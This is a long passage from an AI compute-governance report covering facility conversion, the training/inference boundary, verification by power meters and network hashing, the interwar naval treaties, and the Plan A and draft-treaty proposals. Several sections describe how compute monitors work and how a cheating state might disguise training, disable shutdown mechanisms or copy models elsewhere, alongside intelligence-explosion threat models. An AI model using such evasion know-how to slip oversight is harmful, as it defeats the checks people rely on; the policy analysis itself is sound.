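The cloud company Rackspace is nevertheless adding AI chips to its existing sites. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with AMD for 30 megawatts of AI computing, which it will install in phases from late 2026 through 2028 (Mitchell 2026, *AMD & Rackspace sign AI cloud deal for regulated firms*). The first phase should therefore take about half a year and the whole project at least about two years. New infrastructure for 30 megawatts would cost $150–300 million at Pilz and Heim's rates, so a conversion that reuses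 some of the old equipment should cost less.

Sites like these suit inference much better than frontier training. Anthropic expects to need 5-gigawatt data centres for frontier training in 2028, and Rackspace's 30 megawatts is 0.6% of that. According to Bisnow, a property news outlet, the growth of inference is moving some demand back towards buildings that resemble older data centres. Converted sites can still help frontier research indirectly, because a laboratory that uses them to serve its customers can use more of its largest sites for training.

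### Phone chips, AI chips and memory

A chip factory can switch from phone chips to AI chips without new machines if both use the same manufacturing process. TSMC made the main processor of the iPhone 14 Pro and Nvidia's H100 on closely related versions of its 5-nanometre process. A factory that switches needs a different set of masks (the templates for the circuit pattern), which costs millions of dollars, and the first new wafers then take several months to pass through the factory. Moving a line from one process to another is harder, but TSMC told investors in 2024 that it was converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

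Smartphones provided 48% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, and high-performance computing provided 33%. By the third quarter of 2026, the shares were 21% and 68%. TSMC's revenue from phones did not fall over that period, so most of the change probably came from new capacity and higher prices, not from converting phone-chip capacity to high-performance computing.

If TSMC switched all its phone-chip capacity to high-performance computing, its high-performance computing business would grow by about 31%, judging by revenue. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a 31% gain equals less than four months of growth at that rate. The gain for AI chips alone could be larger, because high-performance computing includes ordinary processors whose production lines could also switch to AI chips. But the extra AI chips would need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory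 (HBM), which have both been in short supply.

Memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they need extra equipment to make vertical connections through the dies and stack them. They also give up a lot of ordinary memory, because HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same capacity, as Micron has told investors. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand by the end of February 2026, to free supplies for larger customers as AI demand grew.

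Micron took about three months to leave a market, but learning to make HBM in volume takes much longer. In its forecast for the Chinese memory maker CXMT, for example, SemiAnalysis allows three years for expansion.

### Where training ends and inference begins

A rule that limits training but allows inference must clearly distinguish the two, which has become harder. Training by reinforcement learning includes inference, because the model has to generate attempts at tasks, which researchers call rollouts. *ROSE* notes that the teams that work on reinforcement learning and the teams that serve customers often work together on the same inference software.

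Running a model (inference) takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and training on that token takes about six. If a laboratory trains on every attempt, inference is therefore about a quarter of the arithmetic. If it makes four attempts for each one it trains on, inference is about 57%. Inference usually takes an even larger share of chip time, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

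Synthetic data makes training and inference even harder to tell apart. DeepSeek had an earlier version of its R1 model answer questions, kept about 600,000 of the better reasoning examples, and used them to train R1 and several smaller models. Producing the examples was inference, but their only purpose was to make better models.

A rule that restricts only changes to a model's parameters would let all of this work continue. A limit on research compute would cover it, but inspectors would then need to know what each output was for, because the hardware and software can be identical whether the output goes to a customer or is used to train the next model.

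### What conversion does to each restriction

Converting existing facilities to AI use weakens a capacity restriction most when the restriction applies only to new AI facilities. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is fairly well protected against this, because adding liquid cooling to an old data centre would presumably count as an upgrade, which the bill also covers. State pauses that only stop new permits would do less to prevent conversion, since a cryptocurrency mine or data centre that already has its permits may not need many more.

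A bitcoin mine converted into an AI data centre still needs AI chips, so such conversions do little to undermine a limit on chip production. Converting factory lines is the greater concern, because TSMC could respond to a ban on new fabs by making more AI chips and fewer phone chips. A cap on AI chip production would prevent this.

Phones and home computers are poor substitutes for AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. The essay cites an estimate from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could organise that many devices in secret.

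Repurposing is a more immediate problem for restrictions on how chips are used than for bans on construction. A government that bans construction has at least a year between the first sign of a violation and the opening of a large new data centre. If a company breaks a rule on how it uses its chips, or the rule lapses, it can move chips from serving users back to research the same day. The government therefore has to notice violations quickly, and it cannot count on construction time to delay research after the rule ends.

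The same flexibility makes operating restrictions cheaper, because chips taken off research can earn money from customers. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives figures for one day of DeepSeek's service. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, which implies about 1,800 chips at $2 an hour each. If every customer had paid the full price of DeepSeek's R1 model, revenue would have been $562,027. Actual revenue was lower because DeepSeek charged less for its other model, gave discounts at night and offered its website and app for free, but about 15% of the $562,027 would have covered the rent.

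A laboratory that suddenly moved all its research chips to customers would earn less from each one. Outside users accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so a complete switch would have roughly tripled the capacity available to them. Prices would presumably have fallen. DeepSeek moves chips to research at night because customers do not need them then, which suggests that some chips would also have sat idle at quiet hours. Still, a company that must pay for its chips regardless would be better off with this reduced revenue than under a pause that left them all idle.

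### What inspectors could check

If chips can be switched to a different use within a day, a restriction on how they are used is only as effective as the means of checking compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in a July 2025 University of Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that countries could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing. They thought verification would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including fast progress in algorithms, efficient training across many small sites and the use of AI for military secrets.

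The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) seems more optimistic. It lists the division of compute between training and inference among what outsiders can verify "today or in the near future". The two publications don't necessarily conflict, because roughly measuring this division with the owner's help is much easier than proving that a hostile government's computers comply with a detailed rule.

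Harack and colleagues compare two places to put the checking equipment. Building new security functions into AI chips would take several years, and rival countries would struggle to confirm that the chips contained nothing else. Devices placed elsewhere in a data centre, such as on its network cables, might take as little as several months of focused work to build, and they can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. Some existing AI chips already have features that help an outsider confirm what code they ran while keeping the data private, so the two approaches could be used together.

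#### Measuring electricity

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether electricity use alone can reveal training. The researchers clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained and ran 17 openly available models and performed 25 kinds of non-AI work, including idling. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It also caught most attempts to disguise the work, though one type was considerably harder to detect until the researchers added another test.

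Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole facility instead. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs that the owner had declared as inference. Most disguises failed, and the most effective one made training much more expensive.

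The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute reading, which would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Combining readings over a day cut the rate to 0.1% per run, which inspectors could probably accept. But the method has not yet been shown to work in a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can also trigger an alarm. Gargiulo and Kulp used real hardware, but only one chip.

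Both methods look for signs that chips are updating a model's weights, so they would presumably classify generating rollouts and synthetic data as inference, which it is. Power meters therefore suit a ban on large training runs much better than a limit on research compute.

Any such method also works only where inspectors have installed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that allows inference on existing models but not large-scale training. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident about what models a country was running.

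### Confining a data centre to inference

Governments could also modify data centres so that they are useful for little except inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the fast links between chips as an important control point, since frontier training depends on them. An inference-only retrofit would restrict those links and monitor the remaining traffic. Customers would notice little difference, because text uses very little bandwidth.

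*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, sets out how the monitoring could work between rival countries.

1. Simple devices on the network cables compute a short code, called a hash, from all the data that passes. Any change to the data would change the code. The inspectors receive only the codes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The inspectors later choose some of the codes at random, and the owner must produce the data that matches them.
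3. Isolated computers inside the facility examine the data and can repeat the calculation, to check that an approved model produced the recorded output. Only an agreed result, such as "compliant", leaves the building.

Random samples can be small. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance doesn't have to be 100%, because being caught even once would expose a government that wants to keep its cheating secret. Deciding what a mismatch means is harder, since a faulty device can also cause one. The working paper recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how they would investigate a mismatch.

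The paper's design goal is a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For the second phase of xAI's Colossus, which has nearly $10 billion of hardware, that would be less than $1 billion, ideally under $100 million. A related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, using existing and affordable technology where possible. It concentrates on customers' traffic and does not cover the links inside the building, where additional devices would give better protection.

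Nobody has yet shown a complete retrofit working. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes an inference-only demonstration as a first step. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, ask engineers to develop retrofit kits. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably have little effect on it, although its author later became more hopeful about stronger versions.

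A data centre designed for inference from the start is a simpler case. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, finds that governments could build such sites with proven technology. The design is meant to stop spies from stealing models, not to reassure a treaty partner, and its fixed software and limited connections would make it impractical for most commercial services. Still, the report suggests that much of the engineering for a tightly controlled inference site already exists.

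In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A would need declarations and retrofits for about 99% of the world's AI compute, while many of the necessary systems do not exist. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a country a reason to stay in an agreement once its interests change. That is true of any treaty, but a retrofit would at least slow down a country that left, because the country would have to restore the links before training at full speed.

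A retrofit therefore gives an operating restriction some of the delay that normally makes a capacity restriction hard to reverse quickly. But a government could then no longer lift the restriction in a day if it turned out to be a mistake. How much delay a retrofit would add is uncertain, since engineers might be able to reconnect a site much faster than builders could construct a new one.

| What companies convert | Ease of conversion | Instrument it weakens most |
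|---|---|---|
| Standard AI chips, from serving to research | very easy: seconds to hours, at almost no cost | training pauses and compute allocation floors |
| Inference-only chips | hard to use for ordinary training, but ready to produce rollouts and synthetic data | rules that restrict only training |
| Bitcoin mines | moderate: about a year, with new cooling and chips | bans on new AI data centres |
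| Ordinary data centres | moderate: half a year to over two years, mostly for inference | bans on new construction that allow upgrades |
| Phone-chip production lines | fairly easy on a shared process: several months | bans on new chip factories |
| Ordinary memory lines | slow: up to several years for a new producer, and three wafers for the memory that one made before | limits on new HBM factories |

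## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 as a historical comparison

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers tried restricting both the construction and the use of warships. In 1922 they limited the size of their battleship fleets and stopped almost all construction of new battleships. In 1930 they agreed on rules for how submarines could attack merchant ships. The building limits lasted until the end of 1936. Germany dropped the submarine rules within two months of going to war in 1939, and Britain and the United States later dropped them too.

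### Ceilings, scrapping and the building halt

The Washington Naval Treaty mainly restricted capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns and usually less armour). It set a ceiling for each of the five signatories (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). *Naval Treaties* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives the tonnage that the three largest navies gave up.

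| Country | Ceiling for capital ships, in tons | Capital ships kept at first | Tons given up | Ceiling for aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 771,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 591,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 415,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 10 | – | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | – | 60,000 |

The United States gave up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Together they gave up almost 1.8 million tons and kept about 1.4 million.

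With a few exceptions, no country could start building a capital ship until November 1931. Britain could build two straight away, and France and Italy could start some from 1927. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

The treaty required countries to scrap ships in two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a country had to make each ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition and other essential equipment. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target for gunnery practice. Governments told each other the dates and dimensions of any replacement ships, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

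The negotiators spared some ships that were nearly finished, partly because of the money already invested in them. Japan wanted to keep its newest battleship, Mutsu, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. In exchange for letting Japan keep it, the United States completed two battleships that were already over 90% built, according to Naval Gazing (2018), and Britain was allowed two new ones.

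The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also required the three largest navies to retire a total of nine more capital ships. Each navy could keep one of these for training if it removed some of the guns, armour and boilers. This partial disarmament was much easier to reverse than scrapping. Japan kept Hiei on these terms, began rebuilding it as a battleship when the limits were about to expire, and had it back in full service in 1940.

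### Carriers and cruisers

The Washington treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. Japan converted the battlecruiser Akagi and the battleship Kaga, which replaced a second battlecruiser after an earthquake wrecked its hull in 1923. All four entered service in 1927 or 1928.

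The conversions were legal and counted towards the carrier ceilings, but the negotiators seem to have underestimated carriers, since the treaty classed every existing one as "experimental". The converted carriers Akagi and Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and carriers soon replaced battleships as the most important warships. Navies would probably have built large carriers anyway, but the treaty gave them cheap hulls and a reason to start early. Unlike a bitcoin mine that becomes an AI data centre, these hulls were converted from the restricted weapon into a more powerful one.

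Navies also built more ships just below the limit. A warship of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches did not count as a capital ship, and a country could build as many as it liked. Navies soon built these ships to the maximum size as standard. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. In 1930, eight years after the first treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan capped these heavy cruisers at 18, 15 and 12 ships, but France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement.

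Some governments exploited the definitions more directly. Carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the ceiling, so Japan designed Ryūjō to weigh less than that. When Lexington and Saratoga turned out too heavy, the United States claimed an extra 3,000 tons for each under a clause meant for adding protection to existing ships. Defining an "upgrade" in the American data-centre bill presents a similar difficulty.

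The building holiday had a real effect, though Arms Control Wonk calls it a "fiction" because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines. A heavy cruiser was less than a third of the size of a new battleship, and no number of cruisers could do a battleship's job. But judging the treaty by battleships alone would overestimate how much it slowed naval building.

### How the limits ended

None of the three largest navies started a battleship between 1923 and 1936. Smaller signatories complied less closely. Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit and misreported their size, and in 1935 France started a battleship that put the country over its allowance for new battleships.

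Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. One country's notice ended the treaty for everyone, but only after two years and not before 31 December 1936. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against any binding AI agreement, claims that Japan began building without restriction when it left, while its former partners remained constrained. Japan did not lay down its first new battleship until November 1937, so the timing is wrong, but the claim is partly true. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed another treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand also limits guns to 14 inches, if the other Washington signatories also joined. Japan stayed out and designed ships of over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

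| Country | First new battleship laid down | In service | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 January 1937 | late 1940 | almost 4 years |
| United States | October 1937 | April 1941 | 3½ years |
| Japan | November 1937 | December 1941 | about 4 years |

Britain had ordered its first two ships in July 1936, and the builders started them the day after the old treaty expired. Despite this preparation, the halt affected the British fleet for almost four years after it ended. The United States was slower. According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States did not plan in 1936 to reach even the treaty limits until 1942.

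It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the small number of ships built afterwards. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues more generally that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made. Congress had disliked the American building programme before the conference, and Britain could hardly afford its own. The treaty probably made it safer for each government to do what its voters wanted, because its rivals were doing the same.

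The United States eventually built ten new battleships and, by one count, 141 aircraft carriers. Critics of an AI pause have cited this as evidence that building surges when a restriction ends, but most of the surge was due to the war.

### The submarine rules

A submarine is hard to see, but easy to damage on the surface, so it works best when it attacks without warning. The London treaty of 1930 took away much of that advantage by forbidding submarines to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew had reached a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close by.

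These rules had no expiry date. Eleven governments restated them in a protocol on 6 November 1936, as the rest of the treaty was about to lapse, and by July 1938 another 37 countries had accepted them, according to Hansard (1938). Germany joined on 23 November 1936, according to the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

The rules collapsed soon after war began. Most of the dates below come from the Nuremberg judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, as reproduced by the history website PHDN.

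| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | Britain and France declare war; a German submarine sinks the liner Athenia without warning |
| 21 September 1939 | German submarines may attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 1 October 1939 | Britain announces that it has told merchant ships to ram submarines if possible |
| 17 October 1939 | Dönitz orders attacks on all enemy merchant ships without warning |
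| 18 January 1940 | Germany extends attacks without warning to most neutral ships in some waters near enemy coasts |
| 8 May 1940 | Britain announces that it will sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway |
| December 1941 | The United States begins unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific on its first day in the war |

Britain had also armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning therefore risked being sunk, and each side's precautions gave the other a reason to ignore the rules. The tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. But it did not base his sentence on these violations, partly because of the conduct of the British and American navies (judgment, next page on PHDN).

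The comparison is a little unfair to the submarine rules, which had to work during a war, unlike the building limits. The Washington treaty let a country suspend most of its obligations if it went to war. But a country that did so would still have waited about four years for its first new battleship, while a submarine commander could stop giving warnings on the day his orders changed.

A capacity restriction may also have done more than the rules to protect merchant ships early in the war. The peace treaty of 1919 had banned German submarines, and Germany did not openly build any until 1935. It entered the war with only 57. That protection was temporary too, since German shipyards delivered more than a thousand submarines during the war.

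Restrictions on use can last longer in peacetime. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They moved their tests underground and largely kept to the agreement, partly because the banned explosions were easy to detect. A training pause would resemble this ban more than the wartime submarine rules, but training a model inside a data centre is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

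### Battleships and chips

People who want an AI treaty often use arms control as a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points out that the Washington treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. The Washington treaty covered so few ships that its list of those to be kept has only 70 names. An AI treaty could not list every AI chip in the world, but it could list each of ASML's EUV lithography machines.

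The R Street Institute objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is true of models, whose size is a poor guide to their abilities, but inspectors can count chips and add up their computing power. However, better algorithms let the same chips do more every year, whereas under the Washington treaty, a capital ship was expected to serve for 20 years. A ten-year ceiling on compute would therefore need regular reductions to limit AI as steadily as the tonnage ceilings limited battleships.

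Giving up chips would also cost much more than giving up battleships did. Battleships earned nothing, so scrapping them saved governments money at a time when voters wanted lower military spending. Chips earn money for their owners and serve hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap, in a section they say Claude largely wrote. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips and chipmaking tools. That policy doesn't need China's consent, but it also relies on tracking hardware, which they admit governments currently do badly. Their argument is stronger against limits on use, since the same model can draft both legal documents and phishing campaigns.

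They also argue that China favours arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, saw the naval ceilings in much the same way. He thought the five-to-three ratio suited Japan because American factories could outbuild Japan's by far more than that. His opponents in the navy saw the ratio as an insult, and their view prevailed. A ceiling that favours the weaker side may still fail if that side's leaders resent it.

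*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on another difficulty, which is that a country must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but what it reveals may help a rival in a later war. Counting battleships gave away little because anyone could see them in harbour, whereas checking what a data centre computes could expose military or commercial secrets. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme, which R Street Institute considers a warning for AI. The warning applies better to restrictions on use than to restrictions on large data centres, which are difficult to hide.

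Even good monitoring is not enough unless governments want an agreement. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Past treaties can show how to design inspections, but not whether today's rivals share an interest in restraint. An earlier article in the same publication, marking a century since the Washington treaty took effect, found that the political conditions behind the treaty were absent among the United States, China and Russia. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which is a small step towards such conditions but does not limit either country's AI development.

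The naval treaties also show how building times affect the notice a country should give before leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which studies the Washington treaty and seven other precedents, suggests four months' notice for an agreement that caps the compute used in training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. Japan's two years' notice, followed by about four years of construction, gave its rivals far longer. If a country leaving an AI agreement already had the chips it needed, its rivals would have only the four months' notice.

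## Treaty proposals that limit both building and use

Two detailed proposals for a US-China agreement would restrict both how much computing capacity countries have and how they use it. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let countries keep building data centres as long as a rival could destroy the new ones if the agreement failed. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban large training runs, possibly for decades, and put nearly all AI chips under inspection.

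### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group sees a 5–20% chance that something like the plan will happen, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens.

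The plan's main aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster.

1. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect the sites.
2. The whole world stops training new models while governments negotiate. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* suggests that inspectors would probably enforce this by checking that data centres run only inference.
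3. Chip designers and factories may sell only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries follow each new chip to a data centre that the other side can inspect, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains.
4. Training resumes, but companies must publish their algorithms and what happens in their research data centres. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
5. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. They stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and AI systems of that level then work on alignment.

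Plan A limits the growth of compute only loosely. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique sympathetic to the plan's aims. That is twice the recent growth factor for AI chip sales. From 2034, growth slows to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Governments also use tradable limits on compute to stop their economies from more than doubling each year. The plan has stricter rules on who may receive chips and where new data centres may be built.

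### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Barnett and two colleagues, would halt frontier AI progress rather than slow it. The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
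| Above 10²⁴ operations | banned, unless the treaty's technical body authorises an exception |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ operations | banned |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would apply to training runs smaller than those behind the leading models of 2025. Its threshold would be a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

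To enforce these limits, the treaty would require owners to keep any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a cluster small enough to be exempt from inspection could not easily complete a banned run. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the threshold. Big data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

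Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap each year's output at enough to replace old chips and allow modest expansion. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking machines would require the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because chips last only a few years, while a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could make chips for much longer.

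Finally, the treaty would restrict research into better general-purpose AI algorithms, better AI chips and ways to train AI across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside some organisations. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised applications could continue.

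### Why each design uses both instruments

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity restrictions | licensed sales of new chips; tradable limits on compute; new data centres only where a rival can destroy them | tracked chip production; a possible yearly cap on output; limits on sales of chipmaking machines; limits on research into better chips |
| Operating restrictions | temporary halt to training; a rising ceiling on capabilities; compulsory publication of research | limits on training runs; inspection of chip use; limits on research into algorithms |
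| Existing chips | declared and inspected | registered and inspected |

Both designs are for a world that already has a great many AI chips, where a ban on building more would come too late to prevent dangerous training. The AI Futures Project sets its deal in the late 2020s, shortly before companies could start an intelligence explosion with the chips they have. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

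Limits on use have a different weakness. If a country's stock of chips keeps growing, an overhang builds up. To address this, Plan A would make new data centres easy to destroy, and the draft treaty would allow a cap on chip production.

The draft treaty restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise undermine its other limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after just over four years, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match what a run of 10²⁴ could do at the start. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers.

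### Making capacity removable

Although a data centre is a sunk investment, a government could agree in advance to a way of taking its computing power out of use. In the example about building now or waiting, this would raise *s*, the probability that a shutdown order works. Several designs are meant to work without the owner's cooperation when the order comes.

A chip with a renewable licence would run only while it kept receiving valid codes. Under Plan A, American chips would need codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. A licence is harder to evade than a remote "off" command, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the network. But a hacked or badly designed licence system might let a cheater keep using its chips, or shut down chips that had broken no rule.

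*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a global "compute pause button" that would combine such licences with other controls. Chips would have built-in limits on computation, authorities would track chips and their users, and governments could cap production. A pause could then take effect through the hardware.

Plan A also includes a cruder method that would be harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the United States could do the same. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that staff would presumably destroy the chips before an enemy captured them. Each side would lose its new computing power with few deaths, whereas missile strikes on data centres near Washington could start a world war. The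 AI Futures Project calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

| Way to remove capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cloud company disconnects a customer | exists |
| Inspectors confirm that an owner has switched chips off | needs no new technology, but no treaty requires it |
| Chips stop without a renewed licence from a rival country | proposed |
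| A global pause button | proposed |
| Rivals can seize or destroy each other's new data centres | proposed |

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimates that controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to be strong enough for use between rival governments, though weaker ones might take months. Scher and colleagues, who cite these estimates, knew of no significant progress by late 2025. They think that governments could fit the controls, once developed, to existing chips in one to two years, if they knew where the chips were. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that nobody has one yet.

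### If Plan A collapsed

Forethought argues that the compute built under Plan A would make a rapid intelligence explosion possible if the agreement failed. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
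|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 14 hours |

The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. In the group's forecasting model, ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by only about 2.5 when labour stays the same. The fivefold estimate is presumably higher because more chips could also run more AI researchers. If each tenfold increase made the explosion only 2.5 times faster, it would take about two months in 2033 and nine days in 2040, which would still leave governments little time to react.

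Unused algorithms would also build up, because companies would publish new methods that governments then banned as too dangerous. A country that left the agreement could adopt them all at once. This overhang would be larger than the one a training pause can create, and more countries and companies could use it each year.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. Forethought contrasts this with a case in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that case, Plan A could make the world much less safe by supplying the missing compute.

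#### Whether countries would destroy the data centres

The planned safeguard is for rivals to destroy the new data centres before anyone can use them in this way. Forethought doubts they could act fast enough. A cheating country might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, send troops to defend its data centres or copy its models to another site before losing the chips.

A more basic problem is that the threat of retaliation might deter the country that obeyed the deal instead of the cheater. Fear of a counterattack stops a nuclear power from striking first. Under Plan A, the compliant country would have to strike first at the cheater's data centres, knowing that it would then lose its own, and it could avoid that loss by doing nothing. Forethought adds that the strikes would also have to destroy the factories and robots needed to rebuild the data centres, which by then could mean destroying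 most of the physical economy.

China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destroying the new data centres would reduce its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. But the chips that each country keeps in storage, out of its rival's reach, are split as compute was before the deal, when China had 8% and the United States 80%. Forethought also worries that if neither side destroyed anything, the deal would have left China much closer to the United States than before.

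Kokotajlo replies that destruction ought to be extremely expensive, so that no country threatens it over a tariff. A country would do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's intelligence explosion. If other countries weren't frightened enough to act, he thinks the danger would probably be lower than it is today, and the world would still have gained several years of slower progress. But this assumes that governments could judge the danger correctly within days or hours. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both countries' economies.

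#### Stopping construction instead

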